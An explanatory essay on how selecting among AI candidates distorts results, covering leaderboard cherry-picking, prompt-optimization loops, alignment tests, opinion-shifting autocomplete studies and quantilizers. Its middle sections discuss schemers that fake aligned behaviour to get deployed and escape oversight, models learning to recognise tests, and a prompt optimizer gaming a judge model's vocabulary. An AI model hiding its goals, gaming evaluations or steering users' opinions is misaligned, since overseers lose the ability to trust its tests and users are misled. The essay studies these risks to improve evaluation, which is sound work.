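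In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announces that four outside organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

Developers also compare candidates on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and if models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then

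probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, found that some developers tested many versions privately and published a score only for the one they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, one developer tested 27 private versions before making one public, which ranked second.

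A version can score highest because it is better or because it was lucky with its votes. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined advantage, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures. In the summary, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points to the best score, but in the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. The gain depends on how widely the scores vary. The best of 10 normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.87, so the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

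LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. This objection is a good reason not to treat either figure as an estimate of what happened on the real leaderboard.

The researchers also ran a small test on the leaderboard. They submitted one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators that the entries were identical. The entries scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

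LMArena replied that the uncertainty ranges of the identical entries overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it also supports the paper's argument, because a developer who can submit a model twice and publish the higher score benefits from the noise. The ranges extend about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, publishing the better of two identical entries would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 20.

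LMArena itself estimates that picking the best of 50 tests inflates the score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this falls towards zero as users cast fresh votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce an effect of that size. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical entries would score roughly 14 points too high.

The two sides also disagree about what a lasting advantage means. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. But votes measure only which answers people prefer, so fresh votes can correct for luck without showing whether the preferred model is also more accurate. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have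 made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

Private testing also gives developers more of the questions that visitors ask. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how much an Arena score would rise. But it suggests that training on a test's questions can improve a model's score much more than its general ability.

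Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard.

### What the leaderboard changed

The operators first responded that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison thought this missed the paper's point. The rule does not prevent selection, because a developer can release whichever version scored highest.

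In its longer reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the broader rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, Arena marks the score of any model that was tested anonymously as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes after release. A developer who wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired.

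Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps these rules but drops a sentence that let developers choose the standing instructions for a public model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena adopted neither proposal, so readers still cannot tell how many candidates a developer rejected before choosing the one on the leaderboard.

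### When a system keeps its own improvements

Luck can also accumulate when a system repeatedly changes itself and keeps whatever scores better. Hu and Tang ran their instruction-rewriting loops for many rounds on the same test. After the first round, only 4–39% of the rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the setting.

A harmful change can look like progress in such a loop. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite will appear to be an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the log will show an average gain of 2.6 points.

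Hu and Tang fixed the plan for their main study before running it. With a 16-question test, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the test than on 600 questions not used in the selection. With a 256-question test, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger test also led to better instructions for sorting questions by type, but not for school mathematics, where there was little room for improvement.

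Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting a rewrite: requiring statistical significance, setting a threshold from a pilot study, and choosing a rewrite on half the questions before confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, none of these rules did better than keeping any rewrite that scored higher. The significance test, for example, also rejected many real improvements.

The researchers got a more accurate measurement by scoring the first and latest instructions at the end, on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, so a developer would need a few hundred questions to confirm a small improvement.

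These loops changed only instructions, not the models' trained weights, but a company that trains several models and compares them on the same test faces the same statistical problem. A *held-out test*, used only to accept or reject a finished candidate, avoids this problem the first time. If developers keep using it to choose among new candidates, it gradually becomes part of the selection process.

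### Rejecting failures and training on the test

Adding questions cannot fix a test that a bad model has learned to pass. The researcher Matt MacDermott explained why with an example. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend for the right reasons. On a given test, 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer trains 100 models, each from a different idea, the results are as follows.

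| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 aligned models | 9 | 1 |
| 90 misaligned models | 9 | 81 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. So if the developer discards every failure and tries another idea until a model passes, the chance of alignment rises from 10% to 50%.

Now suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test. If a small adjustment is enough to make a misaligned model pass, training will probably make that adjustment and leave the misalignment in place. In the extreme case, all 100 models pass but only 10 are aligned, and the developer can't use the results to identify those 10.

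The benefit of rejection depends on the quality of the test and the number of good candidates. In terms of odds,

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

In the example, the odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50% chance. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, the odds are 2 × 1/99, or a chance of about 2%. Several tests can help if they make unrelated mistakes. In the example, a second independent test as good as the first would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. A second test adds little if the same bad models can pass both.

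### Objections to the example

The calculation assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently. A reader objected that alignment may be easy enough that many ideas would work, or so hard that hardly any would. MacDermott agreed that repeated testing matters only if some ideas work and others don't.

The number of earlier failures is an important part of a model's test record, as an extreme case shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the same test, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%, because the first failure was evidence that no idea works. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until something passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the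 same as without the test.

Retrying is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer needs five or six attempts on average. If the developer can afford only three, there is a 55% chance that all three fail, and its leaders may then want to release one anyway.

A published response to MacDermott argues that training on the test is sometimes the better choice. Training changes both parts of the odds formula. It may make the test easier for misaligned models to pass, but it may also produce more aligned models. Suppose training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, and all the aligned models pass, as do 60% of the misaligned ones. A model that passes has a 53% chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 50% from rejection alone, and 76% of models pass instead of 18%. If training raises the share of aligned models only to 20%, a passing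 model's chance of being aligned falls to 29%.

The response suggests that timing could decide which of these happens. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, so rewarding good behaviour at that stage could shape values that last. A more capable model may already have other goals and learn to hide them under the same pressure. Nobody has measured these effects precisely enough to say when training stops shaping values and starts teaching concealment. The response also recommends using good tests on trial runs to identify bad training methods and drop them, instead of only discarding each model that fails.

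Some tests can do harm even if developers never train on them. A test that gives higher scores to models that confess fewer mistakes could favour a dishonest model over an honest one with minor faults. Discarding the models that fail would then make developers less likely to choose an aligned model.

Few developers follow either of MacDermott's procedures exactly. Developers do not train directly on every release test, but they see why a model failed and plan the next one accordingly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on a form of deception, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A pass is weaker evidence when earlier failures on the same test have guided the training.

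### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Assuming that misaligned models can learn to pass tests raises the question of what kinds of model survive them. Alex Mallen's *behavioral selection model* approaches this question by treating training and release as a selection process. Whatever drives a model's behaviour gains influence if that behaviour earns reward in training and leads developers to deploy the model. Selection acts on behaviour, so it does not directly distinguish between the motives that could produce it.

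Suppose a company has three finalists for a customer-service model, and all of them answer complaints politely and correctly. One might be trying to earn a high score, which would make it a *fitness-seeker*, Mallen's term for a model that seeks reward or deployment for its own sake. Another might be a *schemer*, which has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well because it can pursue that goal only if the company deploys it. The third might be what Mallen calls a *kludge*, a collection of habits, such as apologising first and checking the refund rules, that happen to work well in training.

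A manager who reads the three models' transcripts cannot tell them apart, but the models could behave very differently after release. The fitness-seeker will probably keep doing whatever the company appears to reward, while the schemer may look for ways to escape oversight. The third model's behaviour depends on how its habits apply to situations it did not meet in training.

Held-out tests can separate some of these motives. For example, developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful and see whether it accepts. A model that cares only about reward should accept, but a competent schemer should refuse, because accepting would reduce its chance of deployment. Suppose that 60% of candidates have the intended motives, 30% seek reward and 10% are schemers, and that the test is passed by 95% of the first group, 20% of the second and 95% of the third. Among the models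 that pass, 79% have the intended motives, up from 60%, and only 8% seek reward, but the share of schemers has risen from 10% to 13%. The menu is better overall, but most of the remaining models with unintended motives are schemers, which are harder to detect.

A flawed reward, such as one that favours flattery, may also put the intended motives at a disadvantage. Developers can correct the flaws they notice, but if they keep adjusting the model until their tests look good, they may teach it to recognise when it is being tested.

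This does not show that most models that pass are schemers. Mallen stresses that selection is only one influence on a model's motives. Models also keep tendencies from their early training on human writing, and training may favour motives that are simple or that need little reasoning. A schemer might fail to recognise a test, or might lose a hidden goal that training never gives it a reason to use. Researchers disagree about how to weigh these influences. Some argue that schemers are likely because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, but a commenter replied that counting goals is not a valid argument without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn.

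The model is also less informative about what happens after release. Mallen later emphasised that an AI's motives could change as it reflects on its goals, keeps memories or exchanges ideas with other AI systems. In that case, a company could choose a model with good motives and still need to check it again later.

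## Choosing among machine-written prompts and suggestions

Some machine-made menus offer words for the chooser to use. A writing assistant may offer the clinic manager the next sentence of a letter, a chatbot may suggest what to ask next, and a coding agent may ask a programmer to pick one of three designs. Other menus offer instructions for an AI system, as when a program writes and tests many versions of a prompt and a person approves one.

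### Writing with an opinionated assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Everyone else used a GPT-3 assistant that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant, without telling participants, to suggest text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad.

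People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in its favour, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Opinions also shifted, but by less. In a later survey, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

Few people let the assistant write for them. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences alone, accepted 11.5% whole, and wrote the rest jointly with the assistant. About a quarter accepted no suggestions. Participants who finished quickly moved furthest towards the assistant's view, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also moved towards it. Most did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of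 those who disagreed.

A follow-up in *Science Advances* recorded people's opinions beforehand, which the 2023 experiment had not done. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran its two experiments with 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group.

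The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggested text in 2026. They chose to refuse, so they were not a random sample. But their shift is harder to dismiss because they probably started further from the assistant's position, since people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted less of its text.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking weeks before the writing task. People who wrote with the biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group did not. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the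 models and measured only short-term effects, so the results show that a slanted assistant can shift opinions but not how much ordinary ones do.

### Judging sentences instead of composing them

Interviews suggest how people can decide on every sentence and still write something they hadn't planned. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each session and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared while people were still working out what to say, and the writers switched to deciding whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which took less effort than composing one. One participant said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

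Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. But they usually asked whether a sentence was acceptable, and seldom whether it made the point they most wanted to make. A manager has the same problem if she approves any plan she doesn't object to.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When the assistant raised a topic, people were much more likely to write about it, even in their own words. This is weaker evidence of influence than the randomised comparisons, because the assistant continued whatever people had typed and its suggestions therefore partly reflected their topics. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, told Science News that he now turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

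### Warnings and resistance

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Naaman says "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Labels on a chatbot did little better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with an AI system. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong made them trust it less and consider it less objective, but did not reliably change how right they felt about the conflict or how willing they were to repair it. A manager who says she discounts her assistant's suggestions may really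 distrust the assistant and still be influenced by it.

These results don't fit well with Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that people adjust for the slant they expect from chatbots. This may be because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants heard a fair number of opposing arguments, which they could use to correct for the slant.

People do sometimes reject biased suggestions. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), some participants received suggestions that were subtly prejudiced against disabled people. They often rejected them, and they improved more than any other group at telling prejudiced conversations from neutral ones. These participants could recognise the bias and object to it. People have less to object to in a sentence about standardised testing that merely leaves out the other side.

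### Whether suggestions make people write alike

If thousands of people pick from menus that the same model wrote, their choices may become more alike even though each person chooses freely. In 2023, Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone or with one of two language models. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), different people's essays were more similar when they had used InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites further studies in which AI help reduced variety across writers and shifted culturally distinct styles towards those the model had learned best.

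Positions can converge as well as wording. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness, and an AI model classified the position each essay took. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of a language model than among people without one. The paper concludes that the essays failed to convey what people thought, but some writers may have become more neutral themselves.

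Some of the evidence on sameness relies on a measure that text length can distort. Researchers usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score two texts as similar when their lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that with some embedding models this score depends heavily on length. When they cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to 10 words and to 150 words, the average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. That difference is eight times the rise Liu earlier reported as a sign of growing sameness among conservative commenters after ChatGPT's release.

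Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length. Although this removed the original content, it still reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. On two technical question-and-answer sites, the same substitution reproduced all of an apparent convergence after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu rated 6 of 12 studies that compare different periods as exposed to this error.

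A randomised experiment by Doshi and Hauser held up much better. Participants wrote short stories, some after seeing an idea from an AI. Stories by writers who saw one idea were more alike by 0.56 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.29 to 0.50 when Liu and Shu measured it with three other encoders. There is therefore good evidence that shared suggestions can make a group's writing more similar, much stronger than the evidence that whole websites have already converged.

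### Suggested questions and a coding agent's questions

A chatbot that offers follow-up questions influences what the manager finds out. After recommending the phone nurse, it might suggest "How much will this save?" and "How should I advertise the job?" Neither question would lead her to the patients who hang up. She can type any question, but the people in the writing experiments could also type anything, and they wrote most of their sentences themselves.

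Coding agents use menus more formally. When a programmer uses one to build the clinic's booking page, for example, the agent might stop to ask where to store patients' phone numbers and offer three answers, the first marked "recommended". Order, defaults and labels can all affect her answer. The agent also determines which decisions the programmer gets to make. If it makes forty design choices and asks about three of them, with three options each, she contributes at most 4.8 bits and has no say in the other thirty-seven unless she reads the code. A box for typing her own answer would help only with the three questions it asked.

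Acceptance rates for sentence completions are weak evidence of how often programmers would take the first or recommended answer. A writer can ignore a completion and keep typing, but the agent waits for a reply, and the programmer may just want it to continue. Even a measured acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because programmers might choose an option for its quality or because it was marked as recommended. An agent's developer could separate these effects by sometimes putting the mark on a random option. If programmers chose the same option 80% of the time with the mark and 50% without it, the mark would account for 30 percentage points.

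### How a program improves a prompt

Automatic prompt optimization searches for instructions that make a language model score higher on some task, without changing the model itself. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely cited method. Suppose the clinic wants a prompt for a model that answers patients' emails, and it has old emails and a way to score the replies. GEPA would proceed as follows.

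1. Divide the emails into a practice set and a selection set, and score the original prompt on every email in the selection set.
2. Pick a prompt to revise from the pool, which at first contains only the original.
3. Run it on a few practice emails, recording the model's reasoning, replies and scores, along with any written feedback, such as "wrong opening hours".
4. Give this record to a language model and have it diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt.
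5. Run the new prompt on the same few emails, and discard it if the average score has not risen.
6. If the score has risen, test the new prompt on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA takes the prompts that do best on at least one email, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every email, and picks at random from the rest, favouring those that do best on more emails. Always revising the best prompt so far could leave the search stuck. GEPA's method can keep a prompt that is mediocre overall but unusually good with prescription requests, and later revisions can build on it.

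Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The prompts also became much longer. For a system that searches for documents in two stages, the original instruction was a single sentence asking for a query. The optimized version is about a page long. It includes instructions to look for what the first search missed, along with sample queries, one of which is about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011.

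The search loop can run without anyone reading the prompts. A company that wants human oversight can have an engineer read the highest-scoring prompt, or the top few, before deploying one. By then the search has selected heavily on the score, so the usual Goodhart effects apply to the prompts the engineer sees.

### The prompt that learned the judge's vocabulary

The prompt described earlier, which raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the model more precise at finding defects, came from a search like this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) first reported the case in its account of several months of running prompt optimizers in production, mostly on legal and commercial documents. The model had to identify faulty contract clauses and explain what was wrong. A second model, the judge, compared the first model's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave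 heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer produced a prompt that made every explanation open with a fixed preamble full of those terms.

The evidence for this case is thin. It comes from one author, who ran each evaluation once, used models from one family and cannot release the systems for others to test. Wahi's later paper on reward hacking repeats the figures without a new experiment. The compliance tests, which scored explanations separately, had at most 19 cases each. A single test would need at least 65 cases to produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures probably come from different numbers of answers or from several tests combined.

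The judge may also have been too harsh at the start. Wahi reports that in another case it rejected a correct explanation because a standard phrase was missing, so some of the explanations that passed after the change may have been sound all along. The example shows that a prompt optimizer can raise a score without improving the work, but not how often this happens.

### What a reader can catch

Anyone can read a prompt and see what has changed, which nobody can do with a model's trained weights. Developers can compare two versions line by line, ask why a rule has disappeared, and restore the old version if the new one fails.

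In one of Wahi's early experiments, an optimizer was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for every item. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty prompt as the best. A human audit caught the mistake, which would be obvious to anyone who opened the file.

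In another case, a data error had marked contracts without required tax clauses as acceptable, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt. A lawyer comparing the versions would have had good reason to object. Reading the prompts works well for catching faults like these, where something important is visibly missing.

It works less well for predicting the effect of a sensible-looking edit. Wahi made five successive changes to the instructions for a judge that rated 54 code repositories. The table shows how many of the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings.

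| Instructions | Exact matches out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Original | 25 |
| Stricter definitions, to discourage generous ratings | 24 |
| Limits on ratings for code with memory leaks | 25 |
| Step-by-step checks before rating | 24 |
| Limits on ratings for a second kind of leak | 23 |
| Explanation before the rating, where the rating had come first | 28 |

An engineer choosing from this list would probably have picked one of the first four changes, which address the judge's known faults, over one that only reorders the judge's answer. But the differences are small, and a model produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories. The table is therefore better evidence that plausible edits can fail than that reordering works.

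Wahi's system also had a language model review each proposed edit. Over about fifty rounds of optimization, it approved six edits that then lowered the results. The worst took a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, which would be a fall from 8 cases to 3 on the smallest, nine-case test. This count does not measure how well human engineers would do as reviewers, but they would also have difficulty predicting an edit's effect, since it depends on the model being prompted as well as on the words.

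The position of an instruction in a prompt can also matter. Four of Wahi's test cases kept timing out because the model tried to open files it had no access to. Adding a plain instruction not to do so, below an existing order to read a file, fixed two. An instruction with nearly the same content, placed at the top and marked as taking priority, fixed all four. Wahi changed the position and the emphasis together, so either could be responsible, but a person approving the first version would have had little reason to expect it to fail.

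Some faults can't be found by reading the prompt. Suppose an optimized prompt tells the clinic's model to offer every caller with a rash an appointment within two days. That rule might come from medical guidance, or the optimizer might have inferred it from three old emails that happened to involve rashes. The sentence is the same in both cases, so an engineer who sees the finished prompt without its history cannot tell whether the rule is likely to hold for new patients.

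### One approval, many outputs

Approving a prompt affects more than picking a plan does, because the prompt the manager approves helps determine every reply the model writes until somebody changes it. If the clinic receives 200 emails a day and a new instruction leads to bad advice in 1% of replies, two patients a day get bad advice. Because these errors share a cause, they may repeatedly affect the same kind of patient.

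Reading a handful of sample replies is unlikely to reveal a fault this rare. If she reads 20, there is an 82% chance that all are fine. She would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply, and she would still have to recognise it.

Rolling back to the old prompt prevents further harm only after someone notices the problem. If that takes ten days, about twenty patients will already have received bad advice by email. Small edits can also add up because, as Wahi points out, a limit on how much each revision may change does not limit the total change over many revisions. A manager who approves one modest edit a week could end the year with a prompt she would never have approved all at once.

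A prompt can also increase the effect of a later filter. Suppose a flattering but wrong reply appears once in 1,000 drafts, and the filter ranks it first whenever it appears. With best-of-16, patients would receive it 1.6% of the time. If a new prompt makes the reply appear once in 50 drafts, they would receive it 28% of the time. The engineer who approved the prompt after reading single drafts would have seen a fault rate of only 2%.

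## Designs that make the choice more reliable

Filtering can improve people's choices as well as distort them. The strongest evidence comes from *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire-fighting game where an AI agent limited their available moves.

### Narrowing the choices in a wildfire game

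The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile. The other fires may then spread to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense. A fire burns out after three turns. Players try to keep as many tiles green as possible. The AI agent had trained for the same goal on 150,000 simulated games.

The system builds its menu, which the researchers call an action set, in three steps.

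1. The agent scores each burning tile by how well the game should go if the player puts that tile out. The system rescales the scores so that the worst tile gets 0 and the best gets 1.
2. The system keeps the best tile and every other tile whose score is within a distance ε of it.
3. It greys out the remaining tiles, and the player must choose one of those it kept.

If four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.40, an ε of 0.1 leaves two and an ε of 0.15 leaves three. The menu grows when several tiles are nearly as good as the best one, while the clinic's assistant always shows four plans. The player can choose any tile when ε is 1, and the agent in effect plays alone when ε is 0. The system also adds a small random boost to every score except the highest, so that a small change in ε never changes the average result much.

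Straitouri and colleagues set ε by measuring how many tiles people saved. They tried about 40 values, with 400 games at each, and found the best results at around 0.1. They also designed a search method that needs fewer games. It divides the range of ε into intervals, tests the middle of each, drops the intervals that do clearly worse and splits the rest.

At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people playing unaided and 2.31% better than the agent alone. If unaided players lost 40 tiles on average, for example, the agent would lose 28.8 and players with the narrowed menu 28.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent, and people's choices saved less than one more tile. Some of that small advantage may be luck, since the researchers used the same games to find the best setting and to measure its performance.

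The result still shows that a person and a filter can do better together than either does alone, even when the filter plays much better than the person. Finding the right ε depended on measuring outcomes, because nobody could have found it by asking players which menus they liked. It also helped that the agent was trained to save trees, so its training did not reward it for choosing moves that players would approve of.

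It is less clear what the players contributed. In the researchers' general model, a person has information that the system lacks, such as what a doctor learns from talking to a patient. But in the game, the agent received the full state of the forest, so players probably helped by judging close calls differently.

The method suits decisions that people make often and can score quickly. A large group of clinics could use it to decide which patient to call back first. One manager who picks a plan each year couldn't collect enough results to set ε. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from a single toy game.

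### Prediction sets and missing answers

A similar design works for questions with a right answer. A model can give a doctor several possible diagnoses for a skin condition that together have a 90% chance of including the right one, rather than its single best guess. This list is called a *prediction set*. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

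A designer can use 99 past patients whose true diagnoses are known to decide which diagnoses to list for a new patient. Each diagnosis gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so a high score for a true diagnosis means the model did badly. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 past patients' scores for their true diagnoses. The new patient's list contains every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new patient is like the past ones, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the true diagnosis on the list.

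The 90% is an average over patients. If nine patients in ten have common conditions, a system can reach 90% overall by including the right answer for 95% of them and only 45% of patients with rare conditions. The guarantee can also fail if the new patients differ from the old ones. And the doctor can't tell from the set which diagnosis is most likely, so, as Hullman and colleagues point out, she needs her own strategy for choosing.

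If she must choose from the set, she can be right only when it contains the right answer:

accuracy with the set = chance that the set contains the answer × her accuracy when it does

Suppose the doctor is right 70% of the time unaided, and the model's first guess is right 75% of the time. If sets of about three diagnoses contain the answer 90% of the time, and she picks it 88% of the time when they do, her accuracy is 79%, better than either alone. If the sets contain the answer only 78% of the time, her accuracy falls to 69%, slightly worse than without them. The patients harmed most are those whose condition she would have recognised if the system had not removed it from the set.

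Straitouri and colleagues report that earlier systems that required experts to choose from a set of answers selected by a model made them more accurate than either they or the model were alone. Experts using such systems do not have to judge when to trust the model, which people often do badly, but they cannot choose the correct answer if the model has excluded it.

### Searching less hard

Another approach is to weaken the filter. A system that *satisfices* takes the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Armstrong preferred this to a full search because of siren worlds. But a threshold is no protection if the system can meet it in any way it likes. Three-minute appointments would also satisfy a demand to cut waiting times by ten minutes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises a more extreme objection, which is that a satisficing system might build a second system that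 maximizes, since that is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the institute that Karnofsky criticised.)

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, described a design she called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a base distribution of options that people have some reason to trust, such as the plans that clinic managers ordinarily write. It ranks those options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1% when q = 0.01.

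Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) a hidden cost that the score leaves out and that is never negative. A plan in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and a plan below it is never picked. (A plan exactly on the boundary falls somewhere in between.) Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all plans gives

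expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

A quantilizer's expected unforeseen damage is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary plan. If ordinary plans do £50 of unforeseen damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most £5,000 on average, no matter what the score leaves out. Similarly, a kind of disaster that occurs in one in 10,000 ordinary plans will occur in at most one in 100 of the quantilizer's picks.

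This protection matters most when the pool is large. In the earlier example of a million plans, about ten deceptive ones nearly always filled the whole menu. If the assistant instead draws four plans at random from the top 10,000, the chance that any of them is deceptive is about 0.4%. *Embedded Agency (2019)* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

A small pool gives similar protection, because best-of-n selection can make a plan at most n times as likely as it was before selection. The next table compares the designs under the same normal model as before, for a score that correlates 0.7 with true value.

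| How the assistant selects one plan | Most it can multiply a plan's probability | Expected true value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One random draft | 1 | 0 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 1.76 |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 1,000 | 100 | 1.85 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.27 |

The quantilizer does slightly better than the small pool for the same limit on risk. Taylor proved that no other method with that limit can achieve a higher expected score. The clinic gives up about 0.4 standard deviations of true value, or nearly a fifth, compared with taking the top plan of 1,000. That is a real loss if the score is sound and dangerous plans are rare.

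### When the quantilizer's bound says little

The quantilizer's bound on the chance of picking a disaster is useful only if disasters are rarer in the base distribution than q. If one ordinary plan in 50 is disastrous and q = 0.01, the bound is 200%, so it doesn't limit the risk. Repetition weakens the bound further. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is 63%. MIRI notes that quantilizers can do badly in repeated games.

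The bound also depends on where the base distribution comes from, a problem that *Embedded Agency* raises too. If the assistant drafts the plans itself, the bound compares its selected plans only with its own unselected ones. If half of its drafts rely on the same faulty phone line, selecting less strictly will not remove the fault.

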